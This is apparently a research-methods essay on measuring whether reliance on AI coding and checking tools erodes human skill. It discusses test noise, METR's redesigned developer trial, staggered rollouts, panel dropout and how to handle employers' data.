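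A test of error detection can be much noisier than a school exam, so McKenzie's view that test scores are stable enough for one measurement before and one after may not apply. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes measures checking ability, in units of squared *d*′, with a standard error of about 0.8. In their example, reviewers without practice lose only 0.37 in one period. If everyone lost that amount, a study would need about 75 people to detect the average loss between two tests, or about 300 with a comparison group. At three minutes per change, each test would take ten hours. With a fifth as many changes per person, the study would need roughly five times as many people.

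Repeated tests could also show how fast skill fades. Gan and Gan propose estimating it from:

next score = *q* × current score + gain from practice and training

The score is a person's squared *d*′ minus that of someone with no specialist training, and *q* is the share of that score the person keeps from one test to the next. Noise in the tests makes *q* look too small. If *q* is really 0.9 and only 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in skill, a simple regression would give about 0.63. Researchers would conclude that people lose 37% of their skill between tests when they actually lose 10%. To correct this, Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using one half's score as an instrument for the other, a standard way to remove the effect of random error.

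Trattner proposes measuring separately how much better people do when the tool is available and how their earlier practice affects their later performance without it. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the loss of the tool's immediate help for a loss of skill. In one of Trattner's invented examples, people who practised with AI later score 70% unaided, the same as people who practised without it, while people who had no extra practice score 60%. The tool also adds 20 percentage points whenever it is available. Taking it away would therefore lower scores by 20 points, even though practising with it improved unaided scores as much as practising without it.

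Taking the same kind of test repeatedly gives people practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, participants who never asked the AI for help improved substantially between the first unaided test and the last. A payments engineer could lose skill at work, regain it by taking the study's tests and appear unchanged. If a comparison group takes the same tests, researchers can subtract that group's average gain. They could also randomly assign some people to skip the middle tests, which would show how much the testing had helped.

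*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested people's ability to recognise false news without AI at weeks 0, 2 and 4, and 67 people completed the study. Trattner reports that their accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined over the four weeks. But everyone used the AI, with no comparison group that went without it, so the decline could also have come from boredom with the task.

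### Developers who would not work without AI

Comparison groups have become difficult to find. In August 2025, METR began a new version of Becker and colleagues' trial, with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. In February 2026, it announced that the results were unreliable and that it was redesigning the experiment (METR, 2026).

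More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

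Timing the work was also hard, especially when developers ran several agents at once. They often did something unrelated while an agent worked, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the developers and tasks expected to benefit most. The trial did go ahead, contrary to The Next Web's report that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate.

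These refusals would be an even bigger problem for a study of skill practice. The developers who won't work without AI have probably handed over the most work to it, so a trial that loses them would tend to miss the people whose skills had declined the most.

METR is considering several new designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. Short experiments and fixed tasks could still measure speed, but neither gives a skill time to fade. Assigning developers rather than individual tasks would suit a study of practice much better. If the engineer debugs by hand on Monday and delegates on Tuesday, she has the same skill on both days, so comparing those days can't show how delegation affects her skill. METR warns, however, that more developers would refuse to take part in this design and that it would be less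 able to detect an effect.

### Four ways to get a comparison group

A staggered rollout avoids asking anyone to give up a tool they already have. The company introduces the tool to different teams at different times and lets chance decide the order. With five waves, six months apart, it might look like this:

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No tool | No tool | Tool for 6 months | Tool for 12 months | Tool for 18 months |
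| Group B | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool for 6 months | Tool for 12 months |
| Group C | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool for 6 months |

At 18 months, researchers can compare people who have had the tool for a year, for six months and not at all. By 24 months, everyone has it, so an effect that takes two years to appear would be hard to detect. The comparison also weakens if engineers in Group C use chatbots on their phones or borrow a colleague's access.

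Gan and Gan propose this kind of test for an AI checking tool. Researchers would measure each reviewer's expertise before introducing the tool, then record how much reviewers relied on it, what practice and training they got, and how well they did in ordinary work. At intervals, the researchers would take the tool away and test how many errors reviewers caught. Neighbouring teams would receive the tool together, so that fewer people could learn about it from colleagues who already had it.

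Gan and Gan would also assign extra training at random, which is the best part of the proposal. If reviewers with the tool got worse unless they had extra training, lost practice would be a much more convincing explanation than, say, lower motivation. They also say which results would count against their theory. If reviewers practised less and stayed just as good, skill in that task may not fade much. If a little training kept them good, relying on the checker need not be a problem.

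Nobody has yet reported running this test. Researchers could still run it at a company where everyone already uses coding agents, if the company has not yet introduced an AI checker. The test would then measure only the additional skill loss caused by the checker, since the engineers might already have lost some skill from using the agents.

Paying people to give up AI works even when everyone has access to it. Zhao and colleagues did this for two weeks, and 81% of those who finished the longer abstention fully complied. At the same rate of $40 a week, a year would cost $2,080 per person, and professional engineers would probably want far more. Another limitation is that this design measures whether people recover skill after they stop using AI, rather than how they lose it while using AI. They might recover quickly or not at all, however quickly they lost it.

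A gentler design uses random encouragement. For example, a company could offer a randomly chosen half of its engineers a small bonus for debugging without the agent on Fridays. Everyone would still be free to use the agent, so few people would have a reason to leave the study. As in the Copilot trial, researchers would then divide the difference between the groups by the share of people who responded to the encouragement. If only 20% did, the study would need about 25 times as many people as it would with full compliance (1 ÷ 0.2²). The bonus would also have to affect test scores only through practice. If it made engineers try harder on the test, the estimate would be too high.

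Outages take AI away from everyone, including people who would never volunteer. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been hindering them.

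The ban provides little evidence about lost skill, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and people had hardly had time to lose any. An outage today would be more informative, especially in the middle of a panel that had already recorded everyone's practice. Researchers can't plan for an outage, though, and Gan and Gan warn that real disruptions often have causes that also make the work harder. For example, if a change to the payment system disables the checker and introduces unusual bugs, reviewers will miss more bugs even if they haven't lost any skill.

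A staggered rollout is the best main design if a company will agree to one. Researchers could easily add encouragement for people who already have the tool, and they should be ready to use any outage.

### A panel that changed its members

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first wave to 95.7% in the third. In each wave, participants also solved four math problems and said whether they would use ChatGPT.

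The first wave of Hümmer and colleagues' study had 21 participants, the second 36 and the third 23. They attribute these changes to dropout and new entrants, but when describing the participants they don't say how many took part more than once. At least 15 people in the second wave must have been new (36 − 21), and at least 13 didn't take part in the third (36 − 23), though both numbers could be much higher. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a companion paper, describes the third wave as a recruited convenience sample of 23, which makes it sound more like a new survey than a follow-up with the same people.

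The share of students also differed between the groups, at 43% in the first wave and 61% in the third, and the share of women went from 48% to 33% to 61%. Some of the rise in daily AI use could therefore have come from changes in who answered. If the same people had answered all three waves, a rise in daily use would at least have meant that some of them had changed how often they used AI.

Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the lack of a control group, and they ran no statistical tests. Yet they write that the study documents skill erosion. Their main evidence is a fall in people's confidence that they could solve problems alone, from 70.0% to 63.6% for complex problems. In groups this small, that is a difference of one or two people, and it measures confidence rather than skill. The accuracy they report on complex problems stays between 46.7% and 50.0%, with no sign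 of a decline.

One of the study's main findings has a similar weakness. In the third wave, 80.0% of participants who had used ChatGPT, the only ones asked, said they could prove that the answer to the hardest problem was correct, but only 47.8% of everyone who submitted an answer got it right. Some of that 32-point gap may come from comparing different people.

A panel should therefore publish a simple count of how many people completed every wave, and show the results for those people separately.

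### Who leaves, and who changes because of the study

Dropout biases the results most when it depends on skill. Suppose half of the engineers in a panel now catch four fewer planted faults than before and the other half haven't changed. The true average loss is two faults. If half of those who got worse find the test embarrassing and leave, the average loss among those who remain is only 1.3.

Recruiting more people can make up for the numbers lost to dropout, but it doesn't remove the bias that dropout can cause. Trattner calculates that 80% retention requires 25% more recruits. Even if the people who leave resemble those who stay in age, experience and first test score, their skill may change differently afterwards. Trattner recommends recalculating the result under several assumptions about the missing people. In the engineers' case, researchers could calculate how much worse the leavers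 would have to be to change the conclusion. Paying people for each wave and offering a short test to anyone who won't take the long one also help.

Being studied may also change what people do. An engineer who writes "AI" in the first-draft column all week may notice that she hasn't debugged anything herself since spring, and start debugging again. To check for this, researchers can add new participants in later waves and compare their first answers with the current answers of people who have been in the study for a year. They can also ask a random group to share logs without keeping diaries. If the diary keepers' logs start to show more debugging than the others', the diary is affecting them.

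### Tools that change between waves

An AI agent may have had several major updates by the time a panel reaches its third wave. If engineers review less carefully after 18 months, they may have lost skill, or the agent may have become good enough that careful review seems pointless. A staggered rollout adds another problem because the teams that get the agent last also start with a better version.

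Trattner recommends recording the model version, prompts, outputs and error rates. Researchers could also run each new version on the same set of tasks and count its mistakes. They would then know whether Group C's agent made fewer errors than Group A's had at the same stage. This would stop researchers from treating "six months with the agent" as the same experience in both groups, though it wouldn't make the groups equivalent.

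The unaided test helps here because engineers take it without the agent. It still has to cover the work they currently do, so the study may need a core of faults that stay the same in type and difficulty from wave to wave, plus some that reflect new kinds of code.

### When the employer holds the data

The best logs usually belong to the employer, who also decides whether the engineer gets a raise. If she thinks her manager will see that she caught 12 faults out of 20, she might refuse the test, secretly use AI on it, or practise beforehand. Any of these would distort the results, and the engineers who expect the lowest scores would have the strongest reasons to do them.

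An outside body, such as a university, should run the tests and keep the scores. The company could send its logs under code numbers that only the researchers could match to names. Managers would receive only averages for large groups, since an average for a team of six can reveal a lot about each member. Engineers should be able to refuse or withdraw without their manager finding out, so recruitment can't go through the manager.

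This conflicts with safety. A company that oversees payments, or a hospital that reads scans, has good reason to know if one of its reviewers misses most serious errors. Researchers should settle this before the first test. One option is to report a dangerous weakness in the whole group without naming anyone, and leave the employer to run its own competence tests. This would keep the study's scores trustworthy, but the researchers might know about a weak reviewer and be unable to name them.

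### Panels that could carry the questions

Existing studies could save some of the work of building a panel. Understanding Society follows British households over many years and has a separate Innovation Panel for testing new survey methods. Cabrera-Álvarez, a researcher at the University of Essex, cites data from 16 waves of the Innovation Panel between 2008 and 2023. That panel would be a sensible place to test questions about AI use and a short unaided task. Vassilev and Wallace (2021) describe the Online Time Use Survey from Britain's Office for National Statistics, which could supply a ready-made online diary. The survey also runs in waves, but it would work as a panel only if the same people took part each time.

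Earlier studies have combined panels with diaries. *Home Online, 1998-2001* surveyed British households in three annual waves about their use of computers and the internet, and had people keep a diary for a week. Stepanikova, Nie and He (2010), in *Time on the Internet at home, loneliness, and life satisfaction*, used diaries from an American panel in 2004 and 2005.

*Digital Living*, which combined repeated British time diaries with interviews, found little significant change in people's time use when they got an internet connection. It suggests that a change in someone's life may lead them both to go online and to spend their time differently. An engineer could similarly be promoted, receive an AI agent and stop debugging in the same month. A panel would record all three changes, but analysts could easily attribute the effect of the promotion to the agent, so every wave should include questions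 about new jobs and duties. *Digital Living* also concludes that "the internet" is too broad a category to analyse, and that researchers should look at what people use it for. "Using an agent" is too broad for the same reason, since it would cover both writing code and finding faults in it.

The American Time Use Survey's planned AI questions would reach a national sample, but each person describes only one day. A general panel such as Understanding Society would follow people for longer, but it would include few code reviewers, and researchers would not have access to their employers' logs. Researchers could ask the same questions about AI use in both a national panel and a smaller workplace panel. They would use the workplace panel to test whether engineers who practise less catch fewer faults, and the national panel to see how closely those engineers' use of AI resembles everyone else's.
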